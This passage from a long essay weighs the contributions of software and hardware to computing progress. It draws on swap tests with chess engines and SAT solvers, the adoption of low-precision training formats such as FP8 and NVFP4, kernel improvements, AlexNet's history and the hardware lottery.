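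Diminishing returns also make the swap test harder to interpret. In the formula above, raising s by 0.1 raises the rating by the same amount at every scale, but the compute it saves depends on the scale. The old program matches the improved one when ln C is multiplied by e^0.1, or about 1.105. That requires about 4 times as much compute starting from 10^6 operations and about 18 times as much starting from 10^12. Judged by compute saved, the new software looks much better adapted to large computers, even though its rating advantage is the same at both scales.

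Something like this probably happened with Rebel. Stockfish 13 could match it on a modern machine with about 800 times less compute. Rebel had gained about 36 points per doubling of compute, so it would need at least 26 more doublings, or about 70 million times the compute, to close the 941-point gap. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows how much the two estimates can differ when extra compute has almost stopped helping the old program. The smaller figure is the safer guide to what software research could achieve without bigger computers.

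### Neural networks that play chess and Go

Leela Chess Zero evaluates positions with a neural network. In his 2020 experiment, Hippke found that it lost strength faster than Stockfish 8 on slow machines, at least without a graphics processor. It could reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only half as much compute to reach that rating. With more compute than this, Leela gained slightly more from each increase than traditional programs did. Some networks would not fit in an older computer's memory.

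The disadvantage is smaller than one might expect, and in the board game Go it disappears. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a neural network Go program, reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no search. Traditional programs could not reach that rank even on large computer clusters.

However, KataGo's network took a large amount of computation to train, which would have been impractical on the home computers of twenty years earlier. If we count only the compute used during a game, we attribute all the gains from that training to better software. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more compute to produce than the old program's developers could have used. He therefore preferred to compare Fritz with Stockfish 8, because Stockfish only began using a neural network in version 12. Hippke ran Stockfish 13 against Rebel, so some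 of Stockfish's advantage came from computation done before the match.

### Logic solvers on old and new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) filled in all four cells of the table in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. The SAT problem is to decide whether setting each variable in a logical formula to true or false can make the whole formula true. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to solve this problem for tasks such as checking chip designs.

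Fichte and colleagues ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | **53** | **80** |
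| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | **94** | **191** |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, while old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. However, the two groups tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. The problems also came from a collection that developers had often used to tune solvers, which may have favoured the newer ones.

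The new software solved 41 more problems than the old on the 1999 computer, but 111 more on the 2019 computer. Of the total improvement of 138 problems, the new software alone accounts for 41 and the new computer alone for 27. The remaining 70, about half, required both.

The time limit could produce this pattern without any adaptation, so the pattern may be weaker evidence of adaptation than it looks. Suppose a problem takes the old solver 90,000 seconds on the old computer. Making either the solver or the computer 20 times faster would cut the time to 4,500 seconds, which is still over the 900-second limit. Doing both would cut it to 225 seconds, so the problem would count as a joint gain even though the new solver is exactly 20 times faster on both machines.

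The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers that use methods from several periods, all in one style and without tricks for particular hardware. Replacing an older search method with one that learns from each contradiction it meets raised the number of problems solved from 4 to 31 on the old computer and from 45 to 104 on the new one. Tuning to modern hardware can't explain why the gain was about twice as large on the new computer.

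The ranking of the modern solvers is better evidence that adaptation played some part. MapleSat was the best of the three on the new computer and the worst on the old one, while the reverse was true of Glucose. If each solver had a fixed speed advantage, the faster computer would not have changed their order. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected that MapleSat's data structures and heavy tuning for modern machines were partly responsible. On the 1999 computer, MapleSat solved only four more problems than Grasp, a program 23 years older.

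### Similar gains in several fields

Katja Grace compared hardware and software across a wider range of problems in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms produced about a third to a half of the combined improvement.

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Hardware seemed to account for about half of the progress in both games and in a selection of physics simulations. Programs for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed each year when run on the same modern hardware. The record for factoring large numbers grew by about 5.5 digits a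 year, but Grace could not tell how much of this came from faster computers.

Most of the improvements were small and added up to a fairly smooth curve from year to year. In SAT solver competitions, overall performance improved by 5 to 15% a year, but the gains on particular problems varied widely.

Grace usually estimated software's contribution by measuring total progress and subtracting what hardware should have added, which is less direct than a swap test. AI Impacts warned that the effect of a small change in hardware may not hold over decades, since old software often can't use a much larger machine. Grace's figures may be too high for algorithms in general, because the physics simulations and mixed integer programming had drawn attention for their impressive progress. *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats her overall estimate with low confidence and notes that the findings do not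 cover developments after 2013.

### Why would algorithms keep pace with hardware?

The economist Robin Hanson found this coincidence strange in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?* (2013), because large companies develop chips through highly coordinated research, whereas many small groups develop algorithms and copy one another. Yet the two rates of progress seemed to be within about a factor of two of each other. In one production-planning problem, for example, calculations became 43 million times faster over 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms contributed about 1.5 times as much as the processors.

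Matthew Barnett gave three possible sources of algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*:

- Researchers have theoretical insights that they can use straight away.
- Researchers have ideas that work well only at a large scale, so developers adopt them once hardware has improved enough.
- Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and faster computers let them try more.

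The swap experiments suggest that much of the progress would have been useful on older hardware. Stockfish 8 would have beaten 1995 programs on 1995 computers, and modern SAT solvers outperform old ones on a 1999 computer. But if immediate insights were the only source of progress, there would be no obvious reason for algorithms to improve about as fast as hardware.

Barnett's other two explanations do provide a reason. The reversal among the SAT solvers is some evidence that some ideas depend on scale. Hanson likewise suggested that programmers may gradually switch to methods that are slow to get started but efficient on large problems. The chess results are less clear because diminishing returns can produce a similar pattern.

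A swap experiment can't test whether researchers needed fast computers to find a better algorithm, because it measures only how well the finished program runs. Stockfish 8 plays well on a 1997 computer, but its developers tested each change in thousands of games, and they could not have played that many on such a machine. This testing suggests that experiments matter in chess. It is also possible that neither hardware nor algorithms drive the other, and that a common cause, such as economic growth or the speed at which researchers communicate, sets the pace of both.

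Hanson predicted that if hardware drives algorithmic progress, algorithms that run one step at a time should start to improve more slowly than parallel ones. His reason was that individual processor cores were no longer getting faster as quickly as before, while computers kept gaining more of them. SAT solving is a possible test, since most solvers still work on a single core. In a talk about the SAT Museum, a collection of historic solvers, Biere compared competition winners from 1992 to 2023 on the same hardware and rejected the claim that there had been no major breakthrough in almost two decades. This continued improvement suggests that progress doesn't depend entirely on faster cores, though the rate could still have fallen.

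### From chess to neural networks

Chess could be a misleading example. Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that a field with such a long, consistent record has probably progressed unusually slowly and steadily. In other fields, a single paper has reduced the compute needed by many orders of magnitude. The commenter who mentioned KataGo objected that the experiment could not forecast the impact of AI without dealing with neural networks. Christiano agreed that this would be right if neural network research had nothing in common with other software research, but he doubted that it was so different. If doubling the research effort doubled performance in several fields, he would take that as some evidence about neural networks. How much research it took to improve chess programs is a separate question from how well they run on old machines.

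The larger difference is that a chess program or SAT solver does most of its computation when someone uses it, whereas a neural network does much of its computation in training. A fair swap would require training an old type of network with a modern compute budget and a modern type with an old budget. The second experiment takes little compute, and the results so far suggest that adaptation matters. According to a comment in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum discussion, techniques for training large models often do worse than older methods when researchers scale them down. It also says that few people try to make methods work well with little compute and data, so the poor results at small scale partly reflect a lack of effort, as may also be true of chess programs on slow computers.

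Old algorithms are harder to test with modern amounts of compute in language modeling than in chess. Anyone can run the old chess engine Rebel on a rented server overnight, but training an LSTM with 10^23 FLOP would cost as much as training a large language model. The MIT team therefore had to rely on fitted curves to compare LSTMs with Transformers at large scale, and the comparison is still an extrapolation.

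## How long does it take to make full use of a new chip?

The swap tests compare finished programs, so they leave out the time people need to adapt software to a new machine. For a new AI chip, the maker first has to deliver it in quantity. Engineers write kernels, the low-level routines that use its new circuits, and the maintainers of common software libraries add these so that other developers can use them. Researchers then look for a training recipe that stays stable over a long run. Most developers switch only after somebody has trained a large, successful model with such a recipe. These steps overlap, but the whole process has still taken about three to five years for new number formats.

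Faster operations don't show up in FLOP counts, but they make a training run shorter and cheaper.

### Waiting for the chips

NVIDIA's H100 came out in late 2022, but the first notable model trained on it in Epoch AI's data dates from about November 2023. Epoch AI counts models as notable mostly because they are highly cited or set a new record. The yearly counts show how long older chips stayed in use.

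| Chip | Year of release | Notable models in 2023 | Notable models in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 10 | 0 |
| A100 | 2020 | 34 | 11 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 17 |

Part of the lag is the time it takes to train and publish a model, but developers also keep using chips they already own. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 forum post, examined 95 training runs and found that the average run used a graphics processor 2.54 years out of date. The best chip available would have given about twice as much computation for the money. Large runs, those above 10^20 FLOP, used chips that were three years out of date on average. Researchers told the post's author that they didn't plan around future hardware because they couldn't predict it well.

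Developers also keep using a chip design for the largest training runs for years after its release. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest by training compute when published. For five designs, starting with the V100, this time ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years, with a median of 3.9. The figures exclude chips used for such a model in the seven months before the analysis, so they may miss the designs that stay in use longest.

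### Why fewer bits are faster, and why training can fail

A chip stores a floating-point number in a form like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some give the exponent, which sets the range, and the rest give the fraction, which sets the precision.

| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
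| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Shorter numbers also take less time to fetch from memory. Since training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, halving the bits in each number can in principle double the speed of training.

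The drawback of a low-precision format is that values above its maximum overflow, very small ones become zero, and the chip rounds those in between. To use the narrow range well, software multiplies a group of numbers by a common scale factor before converting them and reverses this afterwards. A single unusually large number, called an outlier, can then make the rest of its group inaccurate. FP4, for example, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. If a group contains 600 and several numbers near 10, scaling 600 down to 6 turns the others into about 0.1, which rounds to 0.

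Training can tolerate random rounding errors quite well because they tend to cancel out, but errors that lean in one direction add up over many steps. The loss may then end up slightly higher than it should, or the run may diverge, meaning the loss stops falling and starts to climb.

### How quickly developers adopted 16-bit formats

FP16 uses half as many bits as FP32, but its narrow range meant that small gradients often rounded to zero. Developers had to multiply the loss by a large factor to prevent this. BF16 is less precise than FP16 but has the same range as FP32, so it made this adjustment unnecessary.

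Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traces the use of both formats. Each had early users within two years, was used in half of models by about year three, and was the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it will be standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training may come after that.

Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models. It used a language model to search technical reports and code, and a check by hand found 8 errors in 194 cases. Those errors are a smaller problem than the missing models. Many recent high-profile models have no public training details, and early models to use a new format tended to be among the largest of their year, so the leading companies may switch sooner than they appear to in the data.

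The projection also rests on two past cases, and neither closely matches FP8. BF16 made training easier than it had been with FP16, whereas FP8 makes it harder. If a format takes five years to become the default and the largest training runs use a chip design for only about four, much of the format's benefit comes on later chips that also support it.

### FP8 from the H100 to DeepSeek-V3

The H100 had circuits for FP8 from the start, but software support was limited. The blog post *the state of fp8 training* (2025) quotes an early paper that describes NVIDIA's Transformer Engine as the only usable framework. Transformer Engine used FP8 only for matrix multiplication and gave each matrix a single scale factor. It often based this factor on the largest values from previous steps, because finding the current maximum first would require another pass through the data.

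Early results looked promising partly because the runs were short. According to the same post, researchers who trained for longer found that outliers became much more common after 100 billion tokens and a serious problem at about 200 billion. They traced the problem to SwiGLU, the component that transforms the signal inside each layer. They kept training stable for 2 trillion tokens by changing how the network handled SwiGLU's output.

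In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), it was the first large open-source model trained in FP8.

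For the recipe in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek first had to limit the effect of outliers. It gave every group of 128 activations (the signals that pass through the network) its own scale factor, and did the same for every 128 × 128 block of parameters. An outlier among the activations could then distort at most 127 others instead of a whole matrix. Because the numbers in each group needed less range, DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 format throughout, whereas earlier recipes had switched to E5M2 for the backward pass.

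Addition was a less obvious problem. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum, often of thousands of products, and the H800's FP8 circuits kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore moved the running total to the chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. They also applied the scale factors there, because the FP8 circuits could not.

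DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the network in BF16 or FP32, including attention, normalisation and the component that chooses which sub-networks process each token. It kept a master copy of the parameters in FP32 because rounding would otherwise erase tiny corrections. On two smaller models trained for about a trillion tokens, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. DeepSeek relied on these tests for the full model, so nobody knows exactly how much FP8 raised the loss at that size.

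*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's need for custom kernels as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were not economical. If those methods had been stable enough, DeepSeek would have had little reason to write its own kernels. The inference seems fair, and it means developers needed about two years after the H100's release to get from working circuits to a convincing public example of their use.

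Engineers then had to redo part of this work for the next generation of chips. Blackwell, which NVIDIA announced in 2024, applies scale factors inside its matrix circuits, as DeepSeek had asked chip makers to do. It does this for MXFP8, a format in which every 32 numbers share a scale factor that must be a power of two. DeepSeek's scale factors could take other values, so NVIDIA's library has to convert them to imitate that recipe on Blackwell, as *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes a common training library, recommends DeepSeek-style blocks on the H100's generation but makes MXFP8 the default FP8 recipe on Blackwell.

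*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists changes the switch requires in how the software converts numbers, arranges scale factors, stores activations, sends data between sub-networks and updates the low-precision parameters after each step. Even among Blackwell chips, the data-centre and desktop versions need different multiplication instructions.

### Four-bit training on Blackwell

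Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's version of the format, NVFP4, gives every 16 numbers an FP8 scale factor and each whole matrix an additional FP32 one. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with a recipe that has four main parts:

- Keep about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, in a higher precision.
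- Before calculating the corrections to the parameters, mix neighbouring numbers together with a random Hadamard transform, which spreads each outlier across its group. The multiplication cancels the mixing out.
- Scale the parameters in 16 × 16 blocks, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values.
- Round the corrections up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average right. For example, 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise.

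Removing any one of these made training worse. With all four, the loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training, and the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on a difficult general-knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model, but was a few points worse at programming.

The recipe for training with 4-bit numbers isn't settled. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several versions on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. When they used 4-bit numbers in every layer, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens, although a very similar recipe had worked on small models over short runs. The ranking of the recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and some of the weaker ones looked better at first.

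This helps explain why finding a stable recipe takes so long. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the failed run used about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP before the problem appeared, so a test with much less compute would have missed it.

NVIDIA has since used 4-bit training at a much larger scale. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, again with the last 15% of its layers in a higher precision. To check the training, NVIDIA copied the model at three points, switched the copies to BF16 and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. The average loss gap between the copies and the 4-bit model was below 0.4%. But each copy had been trained in 4-bit until the switch, so the test can't show how good a model trained in BF16 from the start would have been.

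The rule about the last layers has an exception. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last layers. Their architecture repeatedly normalises the numbers inside the network, which may limit outliers. They switched to BF16 for the last 1.5 trillion tokens of the main run.

### Promised and achieved speed

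*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists 4-bit multiplication as 4 times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and 6 times as fast on the GB300, both Blackwell products. Whole training runs speed up much less. NVIDIA measured the following speeds for an 8-billion-parameter model on B200 chips, which are also Blackwell chips.

| Format | Trillion operations per second per chip | Speed relative to BF16 |
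|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 1× |
| FP8, one scale per matrix | 1,547 | 1.33× |
| MXFP8 | 1,540 | 1.32× |
| NVFP4, last four layers in BF16 | 1,850 | 1.59× |

The reason is that matrix multiplication takes up only part of the time. Suppose it accounts for a share p of a BF16 run, and a new format makes it s times faster. The whole run then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If p is 0.5, with s = 2 for FP8 and s = 4 for NVFP4, the predicted speedups are 1.33× and 1.6×, almost exactly what NVIDIA measured. By this estimate, about half the time is spent on work that the new formats don't speed up, such as attention, moving data and the layers left in BF16. Even infinitely fast 4-bit multiplication would only double the overall speed. The estimate is rough because it ignores the time spent converting numbers, and because the 4-bit run processed larger batches on each chip. Fishman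 and colleagues got a smaller speedup of about 1.2× from 4-bit training.

A slightly higher loss reduces the benefit further. The best recipe that Agrusa and colleagues tested on an 8-billion-parameter model ended with a loss almost 1.2% above that of BF16 training. With the slope that Kaplan and colleagues found, closing that gap would take about 27% more compute (1.012^20 ≈ 1.27), so a 1.59× speed-up would be worth only about 1.25×. A 0.4% gap would take about 8% more compute to close.

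This calculation may be too pessimistic, because benchmark scores barely changed in NVIDIA's tests. Switching to BF16 near the end of a run also recovers part of the lost accuracy. But the calculation shows that a chip's speed in a new format is a poor measure of how much a developer gains from using it.

### Will FP8 be standard by 2028?

Some developers were ahead of Epoch AI's projection by 2026. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* called FP8 training "widely adopted" in September 2025, and common training software supports it. NVIDIA has also trained a very large model in 4-bit, the format Epoch AI expected to follow FP8.

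However, NVIDIA used the same words for BF16 when it published its speed tests. Most of the public evidence on 4-bit training also comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips and can prepare software before customers receive them. Even so, Nemotron 3 Ultra came about 27 months after NVIDIA announced Blackwell, while DeepSeek-V3 came 33 months after it announced the H100. Without a newer count of models, 2028 still looks like a reasonable estimate for the typical developer, though it is probably late for the leaders. Some developers may go straight from BF16 to 4-bit and never use FP8 much.

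### Better kernels for the same chip

Software for a chip can keep improving even if the number format stays the same. FlashAttention is a family of kernels for attention, the part of a Transformer that uses information from earlier tokens. These kernels calculate the same result as a standard program but move less data in and out of memory. Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced the first version in *FlashAttention* (2022), two years after the release of the A100.

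In *FlashAttention-2* (2023), Dao roughly doubled the speed, reaching 50 to 73% of the A100's theoretical maximum. By then the H100 was on the market, and the same kernel used only 35% of that chip's capacity. Jay Shah and colleagues raised this to as much as 75% with *FlashAttention-3* (2024), released almost two years after the H100. Kernel writers thus took a couple of years to catch up with each new chip, although developers could use the older version in the meantime.

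MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed standard, so repeated entries on the same hardware show how much the software has improved. NVIDIA's entry with 512 H100s for a model the size of GPT-3 was about 27% faster in June 2024 than a year earlier. This gain is useful but small compared with the differences between chip generations.

### A fast case: DAWNBench

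In DAWNBench, a Stanford University contest, entrants competed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet as quickly or cheaply as possible. Dorner cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that the cost fell 184-fold between October 2017 and September 2018, from $2,323 to about $13. In another entry, the time fell from more than 10 days to 18 minutes, and the cost fell more than ninefold.

Much of the gain came from a poor starting point. Dorner notes that a second early entry cost only $1,113, which would reduce the gain from 184-fold to 88-fold. Better learning algorithms probably explain only a small part of the rest. If the FLOP needed had halved every 16 months, the usual rate for ImageNet, it would have fallen about 1.6-fold over those 11 months.

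Entrants could skip most of the slow steps. Cloud companies already rented out V100s, which had fast circuits for FP16, and a workable FP16 recipe was available. Fast.ai, which set the 18-minute record, rented 128 of these chips. It trained on small images first and larger ones later, which saved computation early in the run. It also used a high learning rate that changed during training.

The task also made experiments quick. After the first improvements, a run took hours at most, so entrants could see whether an idea reached the target and try another the same day. They could also copy one another, because the contest encouraged them to publish their code. With 4-bit language models, by contrast, a training recipe can seem to work for 300 billion tokens before it fails.

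## How long have ideas waited for hardware that could run them?

New number formats have come into general use three to five years after the first chips that supported them, but some important machine learning methods seem to have been delayed for decades. LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and AlexNet, a much larger network of the same kind, did not appear until 2012. Working out how much of that delay was due to hardware requires knowing when suitable chips became available and what else researchers lacked.

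### From handwritten digits to AlexNet

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it needs fewer parameters than a network where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The 1989 network had fewer than 10,000 parameters. Training it on 7,291 tiny greyscale images took three days on a workstation.

Larger networks needed far more multiplications, which ordinary processors did mostly one after another. Graphics processors, originally made for games and animation, do many at once. Researchers had run small neural networks on them by 2005, but had to express every calculation as a series of drawing operations, and the speedups were modest. In 2007, NVIDIA released CUDA, which let people program its graphics processors in a language similar to C.

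Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Their program ran 12 to 72 times as fast as one on a dual-core processor, with the biggest speedups for the largest networks. Training a network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. A design closer to a convolutional network, in which each unit saw only a patch of the image, ran only about ten times as fast because it required many small multiplications instead of a few large ones.

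A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained a plain network on one graphics card, using a training method from the 1980s or earlier. The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, a standard collection, while the best earlier, more complex system had misread 39. The run took almost five days, and because the card made training about 40 times as fast, it would have taken around six months on an ordinary processor. The margin was tiny, but the result showed that an old, simple method could match newer ones with enough compute.

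The same group turned to convolutional networks in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011) and set records on two collections of object photographs. On one, training a network took about three hours, so the group could train 100 copies and average their error rates. Researchers who had also put neural networks on graphics processors set the previous record on that collection in 2009.

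AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, which Cireşan's group was already using in January 2011. Its developers wrote that the cards' memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate limited the network's size. Each card had 3 GB of memory, three times as much as the card Raina and colleagues had used, so AlexNet would probably not have fitted on a pair of the older cards.

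### What was missing besides hardware

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. He then added later inventions one at a time without making the network larger.

| Version, each including the changes above it | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| 1989 design | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 87 |
| Modern optimiser | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
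| Dropout and simpler units | 32 |
| About 7 times as many training images | 24 |

Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's signals during training, which stops it from memorising the examples. Together, the changes to the method cut the error by about 60%. They also required 80 passes through the data instead of 23, so training on the original workstation would have taken almost 12 days instead of three. That was still possible in 1989, so a good part of what researchers lacked was knowledge. The comparison is approximate because the original images are probably lost and Karpathy had to make substitutes from MNIST. The real 1989 network made 102 errors.

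Modern knowledge alone would not have taken the 1989 network much further, though. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and expected further progress to need a larger network, and therefore a faster computer. Several other modern inventions, such as ways of keeping signals steady through many layers, matter only in much larger networks. A faster chip alone would not have been enough either. Training was slower on a modern A100 graphics processor than on the laptop, probably because such a small network, trained on one image at a time, left most of the chip idle.

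### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that available hardware and software often decide which ideas succeed. In her terms, an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the existing tools, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks. She dates the first version of their training method to 1963, and researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988.

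Ordinary processors were badly suited to large matrix multiplications because all the data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. Most of the specialised machines of the 1980s were built for logic programming, and chips made for neural networks had too few buyers to cover their development costs. The popular AI languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited programs built from logical rules. Neural networks became widely used only after researchers began running them on chips developed for graphics, which Hooker calls a "hardware fluke".

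The history of image recognition supports a weaker version of this argument. Hooker writes that training networks with many layers on ordinary processors wasn't possible, yet a convolutional network set a record on MNIST in 2003, before the first networks on graphics processors. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 ordinary processor cores in three days, which is about 130 years of work for a single core. Hooker notes that another team did the same task a year later with a handful of graphics processors. Large networks could therefore be trained without graphics processors, but graphics processors made them affordable for a university group.

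Data were another constraint. AlexNet had 1.2 million training images, and its developers still had to work hard to stop it from memorising them. It would have been much harder to stop a network of that size from memorising the smaller datasets of earlier years.

Hooker also expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that AI methods change over months while hardware changes over years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that this may now be holding back text diffusion, because chip makers optimise for Transformers. But algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for chips that are not yet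 widely available, which would also create a market for those chips.

### The Transformer and mixture of experts

The Transformer hardly had to wait for suitable hardware. Its parallel training suits graphics processors, which were already common when it appeared in 2017. That year, it matched earlier translation systems with far less compute.

The transformer may have won partly because it fit the hardware. However, the MIT team that compared it with the LSTM measured its advantage in FLOP, not in speed, so the fit can't explain the whole gain. Popularity might explain some of it. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a fashionable method attracts more tuning and follow-up research, which improves its results and makes it look inherently better than its rivals.

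Mixture-of-experts models took much longer to catch on. The idea of dividing a network into sub-networks, or experts, dates from 1991. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) still combined the outputs of all the experts, and left to future work the saving in arithmetic that makes the method attractive today. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) showed a practical way to choose only a few experts, and used it to make networks much larger. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 was using the method at a very large scale.

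For most of these 33 years, researchers had no practical way to skip the unused experts inside a deep network, and their networks were small enough that skipping them would have saved little, so it would be misleading to call the whole period a wait for hardware. Hardware may have contributed to the delay after 2017, since sending tokens to different experts replaces one large multiplication with several smaller ones and adds traffic between chips. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites several papers on training and running such models efficiently. Developers eventually adopted the method on the same general kind of chip, so a poor fit with hardware can delay an idea's adoption without preventing it.

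### Does reinforcement learning for reasoning need a large model?

Some methods need larger models rather than a new kind of chip before they become practical. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be one of them, because it can reinforce only successful attempts. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, it will solve about one problem in seven at least once. With a 0.01% chance, it will solve only about one in 600, so nearly all the compute is wasted.

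DeepSeek tried this on DeepSeek-V3's base model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. A 32-billion-parameter model given the same training scored only 47.0%, while a distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats DeepSeek's conclusion that small models learn more from distillation than from this training.

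These results seem to favour large models, but other groups soon did better with small ones. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects their scores.

| Starting model | Parameters | Training recipe | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 billion | DeepSeek's | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | DeepSeek's | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | VAPO | 60.4% |
| MiMo-7B-Base | 7 billion | Xiaomi's | 56.4% |
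| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | Oat-Zero | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | SimpleRL-Zero | 36.7% |

Xiaomi's model beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter one with less than a quarter of the parameters. In *DAPO* (2025), a basic version of the training brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 30%, and five changes to the training recipe raised that to 50%, with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. If a small model fails, the cause may be its training recipe rather than its size.

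The evidence is less encouraging for even smaller models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each trained further with reinforcement learning, and found that most were no better than the original. But one version, DeepScaleR, improved clearly on several tests, so the method can work at that size. The original had already learned from R1's answers, which may have left less to gain from reinforcement learning.

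So there is no good evidence of a fixed minimum size. But all of these small models had modern training data, and a small model can use a lot of compute. Training 7 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes as many FLOP as training 70 billion on 1 trillion. The method could well have failed on the small models of 2019, which rarely solved such problems, but these experiments didn't test that. Those models might have learned from easier problems.

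### Ideas that hardware never rescued

Histories of ideas that waited for hardware usually start with a successful method and trace its origins. This leaves out every idea that never succeeded, including those that later had the hardware they needed. It also makes waiting for better hardware look more likely to succeed than it is. Researchers who knew only that neural networks had to wait for graphics processors might conclude that any neglected idea will succeed once the right chip exists.

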